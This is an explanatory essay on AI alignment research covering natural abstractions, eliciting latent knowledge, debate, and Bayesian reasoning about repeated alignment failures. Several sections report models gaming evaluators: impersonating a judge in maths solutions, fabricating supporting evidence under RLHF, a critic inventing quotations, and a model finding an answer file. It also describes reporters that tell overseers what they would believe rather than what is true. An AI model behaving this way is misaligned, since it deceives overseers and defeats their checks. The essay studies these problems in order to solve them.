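Carrying a goal over would be much easier if the new model already contained the old concept. According to the natural abstraction hypothesis, which the alignment researcher John Wentworth has done most to develop, it usually will, because some concepts are so useful for predicting the world that very different minds will arrive at them. Babies can learn a word from a handful of examples, which suggests that they have mostly narrowed down the possible meanings before they hear it.

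*Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) proves when a concept is guaranteed to carry over from one agent to another. Suppose two agents, Alice and Bob, make the same predictions about two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂. They may explain what they see with completely different hidden variables, or latents, but each agent's latent must account for everything X₁ and X₂ have in common. Alice's concept is guaranteed to carry over if Bob's latent determines hers, whichever latent he uses.

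She can be sure if her latent, Λ, meets two conditions:

- **Mediation:** once you know Λ, learning X₁ tells you nothing more about X₂. In symbols, P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ).
- **Redundancy:** you can work out Λ from X₁ alone, and also from X₂ alone.

The temperature of a gas roughly meets both. You can measure it in any reasonably large chunk of the gas. Once you know it, the positions and speeds of the molecules in one chunk give you almost no further information about those in a distant chunk.

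If we can read Λ off X₁ alone and off X₂ alone, then Bob's latent must determine Λ. His latent accounts for everything that X₁ and X₂ share, so once we know it, X₁ and X₂ are independent, and so are the two readings of Λ. But the two readings are always equal, and two things that are always equal can be independent only if neither varies. Λ must therefore be fixed once we know Bob's latent. Conversely, Alice has her guarantee only if X₁ and X₂ each determine Λ, because Bob could use either one as his latent.

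The result still holds approximately when there are small errors. Suppose somebody flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times and records whether heads or tails came up more often, then does the same again. Knowing the second batch of flips leaves an average uncertainty of 0.058 bits about which side won the first, compared with 1 bit for a fair coin toss. The theorem then guarantees that knowing the coin's bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the winner.

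Diamond plausibly meets both conditions too. Any small piece of a diamond shows what the material is, and once that is known, the jiggling of atoms at one end gives little information about the jiggling at the other. A physicist with a completely new theory would still need something in it that distinguished diamond from graphite. The classical-atom agent's goal lost its object because its designer had ruled out every theory in which the concept of diamond could have survived.

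This is a good argument that the difficulty is contingent, but it has limits. Some pairs of X₁ and X₂ have no natural latent, and it's much less clear what X₁ and X₂ would be for fairness or consent than for a gas. Alice and Bob must also agree in their predictions about both, and Wentworth and Lorell say that matching words to latents remains "hard work". The theorem guarantees only that Bob's latent determines Alice's, and the calculation from one to the other could be too complicated to carry out. For example, the program with a civilisation inside it may determine the number of diamonds, but we still couldn't read the number from it.

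### Do separately trained networks agree?

If the natural abstraction hypothesis is true, separately trained neural networks should come to represent the world in similar ways. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) gives some evidence that they do. Huh and colleagues compared networks trained on images with language models trained on text, using 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia and their captions. For each picture, they found the ten others that the image network represented most similarly, did the same for its caption in the language model, and measured how much the two lists overlapped. The lists overlapped more when the language model was stronger. Huh and colleagues proposed that networks of all kinds are converging on a shared statistical model of reality.

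The closest evidence to the diamond example comes from *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models* (2025), which compared 59 models of molecules, materials and proteins. Some took strings of letters as input and others took three-dimensional coordinates. Their representations were significantly similar and converged as the models got better at their tasks.

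In 2026, several groups tested the general claim more severely. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that large networks can look similar just because they are large. Wider networks score higher on many similarity measures even when their representations are unrelated. Deeper networks have more layers to compare, so researchers are more likely to find two that match by chance. To correct for this, they shuffled the captions so that they no longer matched the pictures, and found the score t that shuffled data exceeds only about 5 percent of the time. They then replaced each real score s with (s − t)/(1 − t), or with zero if s was below t.

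On two measures that compare the overall arrangement of the data, the correction lowered the correlation between similarity and the language model's ability from 0.86 to 0.45 and from 0.89 to 0.39. On the nearest-neighbour measure, the correlation stayed at about 0.85. Gröger and colleagues concluded that networks converge on which things are close to each other, and that the evidence for any further convergence is weak. They named this the Aristotelian hypothesis. The study of scientific models came out two months before this correction, so its trend may need rechecking.

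*Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) then questioned the evidence from nearest neighbours as well. Among only 1,024 pictures, the ten nearest may not be very near, and two networks can pick the same ones because nothing better is available. When Koepke and colleagues enlarged the collection to 15 million, the overlap between an image network and a language model fell from 13.5 percent to 0.8 percent, which is still far above chance. But pairs of networks trained on the same kind of data kept an overlap of 35 to 62 percent in the larger collections, so the size of the collection can't fully explain the drop. Given a photograph of a car, for instance, an image network may pick out cars in the same pose, while a language model picks out captions that name the same model of car.

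They also tested whether the trend had continued, using 55 language models. The recent ones didn't keep getting closer to the image networks as their scores on reasoning tests rose. The line fitted to the 2024 models predicted how close the newer ones were less accurately than guessing their average would have. The trend partly continued on two older benchmarks that measure how well a model predicts text.

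Short captions did not cause the gap either. Koepke and colleagues wrote captions of up to 500 words, but the gains levelled off at 100 to 250 words. Agreement between images and text reached 83 to 92 percent of the agreement between two image networks on a measure dominated by broad categories, but only 51 to 58 percent on a measure that compares the full ordering of similarities.

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) is the most recent defence of convergence. They linked all the items in each network's representation into the tree with the shortest total length, then checked which links the trees shared. All 204 pairs of networks shared significantly more links than chance would produce, so the agreement extends beyond small neighbourhoods. It doesn't extend to exact distances. When they also required shared links to have closely matching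 lengths, the agreement score fell to 5.5 percent of its original value. Some fall was inevitable under a stricter test, but the tendency for larger models to agree more also faded. They used the same 1,024 pictures as the 2024 paper, so Koepke and colleagues' objection about small collections applies here too.

How much two networks share depends on how you compare them. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) defines what two models share as the whole set of comparison tests they pass. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) makes the more basic objection that similarity alone can't settle what a representation is about. Two networks might agree perfectly because both have a state that responds to diamonds and to convincing fakes, in which case neither has the concept we wanted.

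I expect broad concepts such as "car" or "diamond" to carry over fairly well between models, and fine distinctions to carry over badly.

The fine distinctions matter for alignment because often only a small difference separates what people want from a horrible imitation of it. The evidence also comes from networks that learned from human pictures and writing, so we can infer less from it about an AI that has gone well beyond what people know.

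### Getting the concept out

Even if a model contains the right concept, developers still have to find it. A popular tool for this is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a model's internal activity as a combination of a few "features" from a long list. Researchers hope each feature will correspond to a concept.

Korznikov, Galichin and Dontsov (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested this on artificial data whose true features they knew. Three of the four leading designs recovered only 7 to 9 percent of those features, even though they accounted for about 71 percent of the variation in the data. On real models, where nobody knows the true features, Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary autoencoders with versions in which they had fixed important parts at random. The random versions did about as well, scoring 0.87 against 0.90 for the interpretability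 of their features, and 0.73 against 0.72 for how well editing the features changed the model's behaviour. A tool can therefore pass the usual tests without finding the model's own concepts. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) adds that autoencoders that work equally well may find different features.

These failures of one tool don't show that the concepts are missing. Developers also don't need a complete list of a model's concepts if they only care about a few. Wu and Tang, for example, needed only pairs of labelled sentences to find a model's concept of illegitimate shortcuts. But this method works only for concepts people can label correctly, and nobody can label examples from undiscovered physics.

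### Having a concept and pursuing it

If convergence turns out to be strong and the tools improve, developers could find "diamond" in an AI's model, and find it again each time the model changed. That would solve the problem with AIXI and most of the problem with the classical-atom agent. Someone would still have to decide how to treat borderline cases such as carbon-14 and chimpanzees.

The AI would also need to have diamonds as its goal. AIXI might predict the world with a program that represents every diamond in it, but it would still maximise reward.

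Developers could try to tie the goal directly to the AI's "diamond" concept by scoring each plan by how strongly it activates that concept. But an AI that searches for the highest score may find something strange that activates the concept more strongly than any diamond does. The studies of convergence measured agreement on ordinary photographs and captions, so they give little reason to expect agreement on the cases such a search would find.

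The alternative is to reward the AI when people judge that it has made diamonds, and hope that it comes to pursue diamonds. Natural abstractions don't guarantee that it will, because "what the judges will believe is a diamond" may be just as natural a concept as "diamond". The AI may learn to pursue that instead, like the robot that learns to get its reward button pressed.

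## How AI systems learn what evaluators believe instead of what is true

An AI that pursues "what the judges will believe is a diamond" behaves well as long as the judges can spot a fake. ARC uses the example of a vault to explain what may happen once they can't.

The vault protects a diamond and has so many sensors and moving parts that its owners don't know how to operate it, so they train an AI to do it. The AI's predictor takes the camera's current view and a proposed sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. People rate some of these predicted videos, and a second model learns to imitate their ratings. The AI then searches for the actions whose predicted video would earn the highest rating.

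No one can follow the more complicated sequences of actions, so evaluators rate them by whether the diamond appears to be on its pedestal at the end of the video. Some sequences keep thieves out, while others leave a convincing fake on the pedestal or a camera that no longer shows the real room. All of these videos look the same, so they get the same rating, which is the simplest case of the evaluator gap.

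Extra cameras might help for a while, but ARC didn't want to rely on them, partly because a clever enough plan could fool them all. Also, owners who must keep adding cameras to protect the diamond from their own security system are already in a dangerous position.

### Searching against a flawed score

A flawed rating can be very useful to a weak search and disastrous for a strong one. Suppose 1 in 1,000 sequences of actions really protects the diamond and earns nine out of ten, while 1 in 100,000 produces a flawless fake video and earns ten. Everything else earns less. The AI tries some sequences at random and carries out the one with the highest rating. With these invented numbers, the results would be:

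| Sequences tried | Chance that the diamond is safe | Chance that the video is fake |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.5% | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 90.5% | 9.5% |
| 1,000,000 | less than 0.01% | more than 99.99% |

The expected rating increases with each row of the table, so owners who saw only the ratings would have no reason to stop at 10,000.

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, observed a similar rise and fall in real training at Google DeepMind. They trained a language model on competition-style maths problems and had a weaker model judge its solutions. They used the known right answers only to monitor training. The judge's scores kept rising, while the share of correct answers peaked and then fell. The model had learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge. These appeared in about 90 percent of its solutions 30 percent of the way through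 training, and in nearly all of them by 60 percent. Meanwhile, the judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500.

The best-known experiment with human raters is older and less solid. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to train small language models to answer questions about long stories and to write programs. They then paid people to judge the models' output from before and after this training, allowing three minutes for each answer about a story and ten for each program. Training raised the raters' approval by 6 to 14 percentage points but barely changed how often the models were right. The share of wrong answers that raters accepted rose from 41 to 65 percent in one version of the story task, from 47 to 70 percent in another, and from 30 to 48 percent for programs. The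 models had learned to invent supporting evidence and to write less readable programs that passed the few simple tests a rater would try.

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found serious flaws in the original study's code. It cut the stories so short that 86 to 88 percent of the questions could not be answered from the remaining text. The reward model, which stood in for human raters during training, never received the stories. The models therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly, though they could still learn to write convincing answers.

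Chandna and his co-authors reran one version of the story task with the full stories and a newer model, and let it reason before answering. This time accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent along with the reward. When they shortened the stories again but kept the other changes, the model learned little, though its accuracy didn't fall as the reward rose. They used no human raters and didn't rerun the programming task, where the software had cut off about a third of the problems. They accept that training on human feedback gives models an incentive to mislead, and dispute only how well the original experiment measured it.

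Hiding the stories from the reward model had accidentally created an evaluator gap. Once the reward model could see them, learning to answer correctly was a good way to earn a high score. So the story results are some evidence about training with a grader who can't check the answers, but very little evidence about how often graders can't check them in ordinary training.

### Two reporters with the same answers

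If the predictor forecasts that the camera will show a diamond because a thief will put a screen in front of the camera, its calculations must include information about the screen. To get at this information, ARC wants developers to train an extra component, the reporter, to read the predictor's internal activity and answer questions such as "Is the diamond in the room?" The problem of training the reporter to answer honestly is called eliciting latent knowledge.

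People can supply reliable answers only in simple cases. They might label what happens when a weak AI runs the vault, because any tampering would be obvious. They would then train a reporter on these cases and hope it stays honest when a much stronger AI is in charge.

But two different reporters would do equally well in this training. One is the direct translator, which converts the predictor's information into human terms. A person might think of the diamond as being in the vault, in a robber's bag or out of the country, while the predictor might record what is at every point in space. The direct translator searches those points for the diamond and reports which of the person's descriptions fits. The other is the human simulator, which takes the predicted video and the actions and predicts what a person who saw them would conclude.

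The direct translator answers from the predictor's internal state, while the human simulator gives the answer a person would give after seeing the video and actions. People supply the training labels, so every label matches the human simulator's answer. In the easy cases, both reporters give the same answer and get full marks. Each time people make a mistake that the predictor doesn't share, the direct translator loses a mark and the human simulator doesn't. When the AI tampers with the camera and nobody can tell, the direct translator answers "no" and the human simulator answers "yes", but people can't label those cases correctly, so the training can't include them.

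The training data therefore can't favour the honest reporter, and any mistakes in it favour the human simulator. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) have since proved a general version of this in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. Training could still produce the honest reporter, because the predictor already has to understand the situation, and ARC thought it plausible that translating this understanding would be the most natural way to answer. But the worst-case standard requires a training method to work even if that turns out to be false.

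### The chain of repairs

Training can separate the two reporters if it includes cases that the human simulator gets wrong. ARC's first idea for producing such cases is to have a trusted person operate the vault, try to fool the people watching, and then label what really happened. Suppose the camera has 100 weaknesses that a person could think of. The operator exploits number 9, while an observer checks numbers 12, 17 and 90 and concludes that nothing is wrong. A reporter that imitates this observer gets the case wrong, but one that imitates an observer who checks all 100 gets it right. The second reporter fails only when the AI exploits something no person knows about, such as an obscure fact about transistors.

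The next repair is to use AI helpers to teach people about transistors. In amplification, helpers split a hard question into parts and keep splitting them until a person can judge the smallest ones. In debate, two AIs argue opposite sides and a person decides which is right. ARC assumes for the sake of argument that both methods work and that the helpers are honest. People would then catch many more kinds of tampering, and the reporter would have to imitate a much better-informed person.

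Even then, the predictor may contain information that is too expensive for people and their helpers to uncover. Gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a network to reduce its errors, doesn't have to produce a network that a person could understand. A network that predicts how proteins fold might cost far less to train than one that can also explain why a particular protein folds as it does. Developers would then have to choose between using a network that nobody can check and falling behind, as in Christiano's story about AI assistants.

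Imitative generalization is meant to spare people this choice. It searches directly for the model of the world that would let them predict the videos best, instead of waiting for them to discover a better model themselves. People then use that model to label the training cases. If this works, they get most of what gradient descent would have found, in a form they can use.

Christiano's objection is another instance of the ontology identification problem. Suppose the search scores each model by how well it predicts the videos, minus a penalty for length. A model made entirely of atoms might predict every pixel. Adding a note about which atoms make up the diamond would lengthen the model without improving its predictions, so the search would select a model without it. People could then predict the video perfectly without being able to say where the diamond was.

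ARC didn't regard this as a dead end. It compared the situation to receiving the program that runs our universe, along with the software that turns it into pictures. Finding the parts of the program that correspond to people and tables might take years, but the right match could be obvious once somebody found it. ARC wanted a way for people to recognise the right match for any model, but it didn't have one.

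After every repair, a reporter can still get full marks by imitating the best-informed grader available, even though the AI may know more than that grader. But the graders are ignorant for different reasons: first the video leaves something out, then the missing knowledge takes too long to acquire, and finally people have the knowledge but can't interpret it. A developer willing to accept slower science could avoid the second problem but would still face the third. Each repair also reduces the number of ways to fool the graders, which doesn't help a proposal meet the worst-case standard but could matter a great deal in practice.

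### Penalising the simulator

ARC also looked for ways to tell the reporters apart by how they compute their answers. Each penalty below ought to favour the direct translator, and each has a counterexample:

| What training penalises | Why this should hurt the human simulator | How a bad reporter could survive |
|---|---|---|
| Complexity | It has to contain a whole model of human reasoning | If the predictor is huge, translating it may be even more complex |
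| Computing time | It has to reason its way through a person's picture of the world | If the training questions are easy, this takes little time |
| Use of results that the predictor computes late | It needs the finished video, while the theft comes earlier in the calculation | It can answer as soon as it's clear that nobody would notice a theft |
| Working with many different predictors | It needs only the video, so almost any predictor will do | It can memorise its own predictor and give nonsense answers with any other |
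| Inconsistency between cases | People may notice that it reports tampering only when they could see it themselves | It can work out which answers would look consistent |

Penalizing computing time looked the most promising, because a direct translator can reuse the hard reasoning the predictor has already done. ARC couldn't rule out that some set of training questions would be hard enough to make honest translation the fastest way to answer, and left this for further research. In 2021 it saw little reason to think that researchers were stuck.

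### Giving the judge a critic

Kenton and colleagues tested whether debate could prevent the decline they had seen in maths. They trained one model to play both Alice, who solves a problem, and Bob, who argues that her solution is wrong. The judge read both and voted eight times. If six votes went to Alice, she received 0.75 and Bob 0.25.

With Bob present, the judge's verdicts stayed accurate for much longer. Alice's accuracy peaked at 74.7 percent, compared with 72.6 percent without him, and didn't collapse afterwards. A model rewarded for matching the known answers reached 77.3 percent, so debate closed about 45 percent of the gap. The steadier accuracy probably matters more than the higher peak, because developers who don't know the answers can't tell when to stop training.

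At first Bob learned to write very long critiques and won almost every debate, because the judge was biased towards length. Kenton and colleagues fixed this with a word limit, which also prevented Bob from explaining subtle errors at length. They think critics will learn to exploit the judge unless something restrains them. They also tried a weaker judge that couldn't reason before answering and had to reply in fewer than 50 words. With this judge, Bob invented quotations and falsely accused Alice of misreading the problem. Letting Alice reply brought her accuracy almost back to its level with the stronger judge.

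In another test, they trained Bob, the critic, with the known answers. He learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones accurately, but he improved only slowly when they rewarded him for convincing the weak judge of the truth.

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tested when a critic helps. They paired five strong models with weaker judges on programming problems and grid puzzles, without any further training. Their score averaged the judge's accuracy on right answers and its accuracy on wrong ones. Adding a critic raised the score by 14 to 16 points in three pairings and made no measurable difference in the other two. The gains came mostly from judges endorsing fewer wrong answers.

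In the three pairings where debate helped, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked what the critic said. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge checked less once a critic was present, treating the critic's objection as testimony to summarise. Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that five pairings are too few to establish a rule. But an AI critic far more capable than its judges should easily be better than them at telling right answers from wrong ones. Whether its claims get checked depends on the judges, and checking may get harder as the arguments get harder to follow.

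Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, ran experiments on debate with 507 human participants. The questions were about little-known developments in science and technology, and about half of the participants started with a false belief about the topic. Each participant chose between two statements, read a short debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 percent. When a single adviser argued for one of the two statements, sometimes the false one, accuracy went from 51.3 to 48.8 percent, which was not a significant change.

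This is encouraging, but people who had read a debate still chose the wrong statement more than 40 percent of the time. The debate group also started ten points lower than the other group, so part of its gain may be regression to the mean. When participants then answered a different question on the same topic, accuracy rose from 50.6 to 58.4 percent. Carro and colleagues take this as a sign that the benefit carried over, but a difference of that size could easily be chance. Groups did better, with accuracy rising from 45.8 to 65.3 percent when the researchers combined their answers by weighted vote.

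AI judges benefited less reliably from debate. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from about 85 to 90 percent, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from about 85 to 79 percent, though the fall wasn't quite statistically significant. In groups of similar AI judges, a lone judge with the right answer was more likely to give it up than a lone judge with the wrong answer was to correct it. In more varied groups, the reverse was true. These results matter more than the human ones for developers who hope to automate oversight, because they would mostly be using AI judges.

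### Arguments that nobody can check

These debates were short, but debaters can also handle questions too large to argue in a few hundred words by narrowing the dispute to one detail. For example, one AI might write a large program and another might claim that a certain function returns the wrong value. The first traces through the function, the second disputes one step, and they end up disagreeing about which version of a library the company uses. A person can look that up without understanding the rest of the program.

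A dishonest debater can split an easy question into claims so hard that nobody can tell which one is false. Its opponent may know there is a mistake but can't point to it. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) say in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* that this "obfuscated arguments problem" arose naturally in earlier experiments. One known solution is to make debaters write out their whole argument in steps that a person can judge, but this gives up the advantage of examining only a small part of it.

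Brown-Cohen and colleagues instead change what the opponent has to do. Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into smaller ones. Bob, the estimator, gives each a probability of being true, without having to find the false one. Alice then picks one of his probabilities and argues that it is too high or too low, and the debate moves on to that claim.

Suppose Alice defends a false conclusion to Bob with a 1,000-step argument. Exactly one step is wrong, and neither of them can find it. If Bob had to name the bad step, he would have a 1 in 1,000 chance of being right. Instead, he gives each step a 99.9 percent probability of being correct. Alice can't show that any of these probabilities is off, because she knows no more than he does. Together, the probabilities imply that the argument contains one mistake on average, so it doesn't establish her conclusion.

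Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest Bob can win on average against false arguments like this one without using much more computing power than Alice. But some correct arguments lose too. If all 1,000 steps are right and Bob gives each a 99.9 percent chance of being right, he is off by only a tenth of a percentage point on each. Alice gains very little by exposing such a small error, but 1,000 of them are enough to ruin her argument. She is guaranteed to win only if she can find a stable argument, meaning one whose conclusion doesn't depend on tiny changes in the probabilities. For software, she might provide many overlapping tests, so that the evidence as a whole is still convincing even if Bob slightly doubts each test.

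The first version of the main theorem mistakenly defined stability by conditional probabilities (how likely each claim is given the others) instead of the probability of each claim on its own. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found the error and repaired the proof. The corrected version dates from July 2026.

A serious difficulty for debate turned out to be at least partly soluble, but this doesn't settle what happens in the vault. The theorem assumes that human judgements of the smallest claims are correct, and it applies to questions that break down into such claims. ARC worried that, even if debate had no other problems, a predictor may know things for which no feasible argument of this kind exists.

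### Reading the answer from inside

Developers could look for the answer in the model's internal activity instead of relying on arguments. The usual tool is a probe, a simple classifier trained on that activity. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* describes a test of probes on language models trained to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. Linear probes, especially in the middle layers, usually recovered the right answer even when the model gave the wrong one.

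That shows a model can represent a truth it doesn't output, in a form that is easy to read. But the researchers knew the answers, so what the model represented as true matched what a well-informed person would believe. A probe that had learned to detect what such a person would believe would have looked just as good.

Wen and colleagues found that methods that detect a planted fault may not detect an accidental one. Their probe was almost perfect at detecting a model deliberately trained to write flawed programs when it saw a trigger, but it did no better than chance on models that had become misleading through ordinary feedback training. Some of this may be because the models were given shortened stories. If a model never saw the passage that answers a question, it has no hidden answer for a probe to find.

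A trained explainer, such as ARC's reporter, answers questions about another network in words. It can express far more than a linear probe, but it also has more capacity to learn how people reason, as the human simulator does. A linear probe is too simple to learn that by itself, though it could still pick up the network's own estimate of what people will believe, if the network has one.

### From easy questions to hard ones

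The original hope was that a model trained where people can check the answers would stay truthful where they can't. Some evidence suggests that models can improve on their teachers. In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) discuss earlier work in which a strong model trained on a weaker model's flawed labels avoided some, but not all, of the errors. They suggest that systematic errors, such as always agreeing with the user, are the most likely to survive because they are simple to learn and earn a lot of reward. This is a problem for eliciting latent knowledge, because "answer as a person would" could survive for the same reasons.

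One proposed method tells the model during training how good each grader is. When developers release the model, they describe to it a better grader than any used in training and hope it behaves as if that grader were judging it.

In one experiment, a model had to say whether a user's answer to a one-digit addition problem was right. Rejecting a wrong answer earned 1 point, and agreeing with it earned *s* points. The value of *s*, the grader's suggestibility, varied from 0.5 to 1.5. Models that weren't told *s* wrongly agreed with the user in 47.9 percent of cases and had an accuracy of 51.5 percent. Models that were told *s* in training, and were then told that the grader wasn't suggestible at all, wrongly agreed in 21.6 percent of cases and had an accuracy of 73.8 percent. Results varied widely between training runs. Six of the nine learned to use the description of the grader, while the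 other three stayed as agreeable as ever.

The reward rule explains much of this. If the values of *s* were evenly spread, agreeing with a wrong answer earned 1 point on average, the same as rejecting it, so a model without information about *s* had no incentive to object. A model with that information could identify the cases where *s* was below 1 and the truthful response earned more. It had therefore already been rewarded for being truthful, and only had to continue when the grader was slightly stricter than those it had encountered.

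In the other experiment, Harris and colleagues trained a model on politically slanted articles and then asked it for unbiased ones. An AI grader rated 64.8 percent of its responses as even-handed when the training articles had labels describing their slant, and 49.8 percent when they didn't. Before this training, the model had scored 82 percent, though it also refused more often, so the labels prevented a little under half of the drop.

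Both experiments are small, and Harris and colleagues present them only as a first demonstration. Both also concern things the model could already do or knew at least roughly. If developers in the vault example ask for the answer that would satisfy an evaluator who can't be fooled, the model might report what it knows, or it might imitate a very clever person who checks the camera for all 100 weaknesses and still misses the trick with the transistors.

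### Answers that can be checked

The evaluator gap is much narrower when something more reliable than opinion decides whether an answer is right. The clearest case is a mathematical proof written for a proof checker such as Lean. The checker verifies every step by fixed rules, so a confident tone or an impersonation of the judge has no effect on it. Nobody has to follow the whole proof or look for a faulty step. People still have to check that the formal statement matches what they meant, but the statement is usually far shorter than the proof.

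Other checks leave more room for error. A program can pass every test and fail on something the tests don't cover, and a model may find the answer file, as o3 did in Thaman's experiment. In Kenton and colleagues' maths problems, a solution could earn full marks by reaching the right answer through bad reasoning. The model rewarded for matching known answers also did noticeably better on problems it had trained on than on new ones, a larger gap than with an AI judge. So even an accurate score doesn't guarantee that a model learns what its developers hoped.

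Nobody knows how to write "the diamond is in the vault" as a statement that a proof checker could verify, because somebody has to supply facts about the world. Judging a research plan or a long report raises similar difficulties. Kenton and colleagues think the most important open question is whether debate will still help when the answer can't be verified. They expect judges to find persuasive nonsense harder to detect in such cases. Elasky and colleagues leave open whether their results extend beyond code and puzzles.

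It is hard to design experiments that test whether a method brings judges closer to the truth, because researchers need to know the truth themselves to measure this. They can hide it from the judges, as Carro and colleagues did by recruiting people who weren't experts. But the vault's owners would need the method to work on questions that only the AI can answer.

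## How far a run of failures should shift the odds

A simple calculation can illustrate how strongly a run of failures points to an obstruction in the problem itself. Nobody has measured the numbers it uses, but it shows which ones matter most.

Suppose you start out thinking there is a 20 percent chance that no solution exists, and then learn that 20 proposals have failed. If no solution exists, they all had to fail. If one does exist, each independent try had some chance *p* of finding it, so *n* tries would all miss it with probability (1 − p)^n. By Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability on new evidence, the probability of an obstruction is now

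c / (c + (1 − c) × (1 − p)^n)

where *c* is the probability you started with.

| Independent tries (n) | Chance of success per try if a solution exists (p) | Probability of an obstruction |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10% | 67% |
| 20 | 1% | 23% |
| 3 | 10% | 26% |

In the first row, a soluble problem would produce 20 failures in a row only about one time in eight, so the failures are fairly strong evidence of an obstruction. In the second, it would do so about four times in five, so they are hardly any evidence. The third row covers the case where the 20 proposals were so alike that they amount to three independent tries.

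### Choosing the inputs

The starting probability of an obstruction depends on what counts as a solution. An obstruction to meeting the worst-case standard is much more plausible than an obstruction to avoiding disaster. In *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities*, Yudkowsky (2022) asks only for a significant chance that anyone survives, and even he writes that none of his case is "about anything being impossible in principle". Two reasonable people can still disagree widely after seeing the same failures. After 20 independent failures at p = 10 percent, someone who starts at 1 percent reaches only 8 percent, while someone who starts at 50 percent reaches 89 percent.

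The value of *p* is harder to choose, because nobody knows how many attempts a solvable version of the problem would take. One rough guide is the amount of work done so far. *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* (2026) uses estimates from AI models to put the total for AI safety and alignment at 3,600 to 27,000 person-years. The same method gives 15,000 to 30,000 for making steam engines safe, and more than 3.3 million for rocketry up to the end of the Apollo programme. If alignment needs as much work as rocketry did, researchers have done less than 1 percent of it, and we should expect failures at this stage even if a solution exists. The post's own guess is that alignment is easier than that and 10 to 20 percent done. These figures are far too rough to determine *p*, but they make 1 percent at least as easy to defend as 10 percent.

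The author also expects alignment to resemble air safety or nuclear safety, where engineers add precautions until the whole system is safe enough. The formula treats each proposal as either a complete solution or a failure, but if alignment works this way, a proposal that isn't enough by itself can still be part of the solution.

The calculation also makes the simplifying assumption that *p* stays the same from one try to the next. *The Ups and Downs of the Hope Function In a Fruitless Search* (Falk, Lipson and Konold, 1994) considers a letter that has an 80 percent chance of being in a desk with eight drawers. After seven empty drawers, the chance that it is in the desk has fallen to 33 percent, about the same as the chance of a solution in the first row of the table. But the chance of finding it in the next drawer has risen from 10 to 33 percent, because only one drawer is left. In the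 alignment calculation, the chance that the next try succeeds falls from 8 to 3 percent. Alignment researchers could become more hopeful about the next try after each failure only if they knew that few approaches remained, as a person searching a desk knows how many drawers are left.

### Counting independent tries

The number of proposals is a poor guide to *n*. ARC received 197 entries in its two-month contest for solutions to the camera problem, and a few families of ideas covered about 90 percent of them. Treating all 197 as independent failures in the formula, at p = 10 percent, would put the chance that a solution exists at about one in 260 million, which is far lower than the contest results justify.

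Software engineers once hoped that if several teams wrote the same program separately, the versions would fail independently and could outvote each other's mistakes. According to *Independent Verification Paths Are Not Independent* (2026), John Knight and Nancy Leveson found in 1986 that such versions did not fail independently, and the accompanying theory attributed this to some inputs being hard for everyone. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) adds that ambiguities and gaps in the specification are another important source of common faults. So alignment proposals could keep failing at the same point because that part of the problem is hard, even if their inventors never spoke to each other.

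Agreement between two checks is weaker evidence when they share a component. *Independent Verification Paths* describes two supposedly independent checks on a satellite catalogue that both imported the same table of constants. Both checks therefore gave each status code the same meaning, so their agreement was no evidence that the meaning was right. Somebody found the errors by going back to the catalogue's own definitions.

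The search for Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, shows how much independence can matter. The aircraft's two flight recorders each carried an underwater beacon. In *Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447*, Stone, Keller and colleagues (2014) estimated that each beacon had an 80 percent chance of surviving the crash, and that a ship passing close enough had a 90 percent chance of hearing a working one. If the beacons survived or failed independently, the ship had a 92 percent chance of detecting at least one. If they always survived or failed together, Stone and colleagues put the chance at 72 percent, the same as for a single beacon.

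Suppose an area has an even chance of containing the wreck, and a ship passes through and detects no signal. The chance that the wreck is there falls to 7 percent if its two beacons fail independently, but only to 22 percent if they always fail together. Stone and colleagues used a weighted average of the detection rates for these two cases. The wreck was in an area that the ships had covered thoroughly, and both beacons had probably failed. Welsh (2014), in a published comment on the paper, points out that the later searchers would have missed the wreck if they had assumed that it couldn't be in an area already searched.

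Aircraft looked for floating debris for almost six days without finding any. This seemed too unlikely if the search had gone as described, so Stone and colleagues allowed a 70 percent chance that it had been ineffective for some unknown reason. We can make a similar allowance for alignment. Suppose that, if a solution exists, there is a 50 percent chance that all the proposals so far share a hidden flaw that keeps them from working. If they don't share one, p is 10 percent. Twenty failures then raise the probability of an obstruction from 20 to only 31 percent, and the probability that the problem is soluble but the proposals share a flaw from 40 to 62 percent.

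More failures of the same sort would hardly change the odds. Even a million would leave the probability of an obstruction at 33 percent, because a shared flaw explains a million failures as well as it explains 20. One proposal that clearly lacks the suspected flaw would be much more informative.

### What the sameness of the failures adds

So far the calculation has used only the fact that the proposals failed. Suppose also that six of them failed in the same way. If there are five equally likely kinds of flaw and the six flaws are independent, the chance that all six are of the same kind is 1 in 3,125. The first flaw can be of any kind, and each of the other five has a one-in-five chance of matching it.

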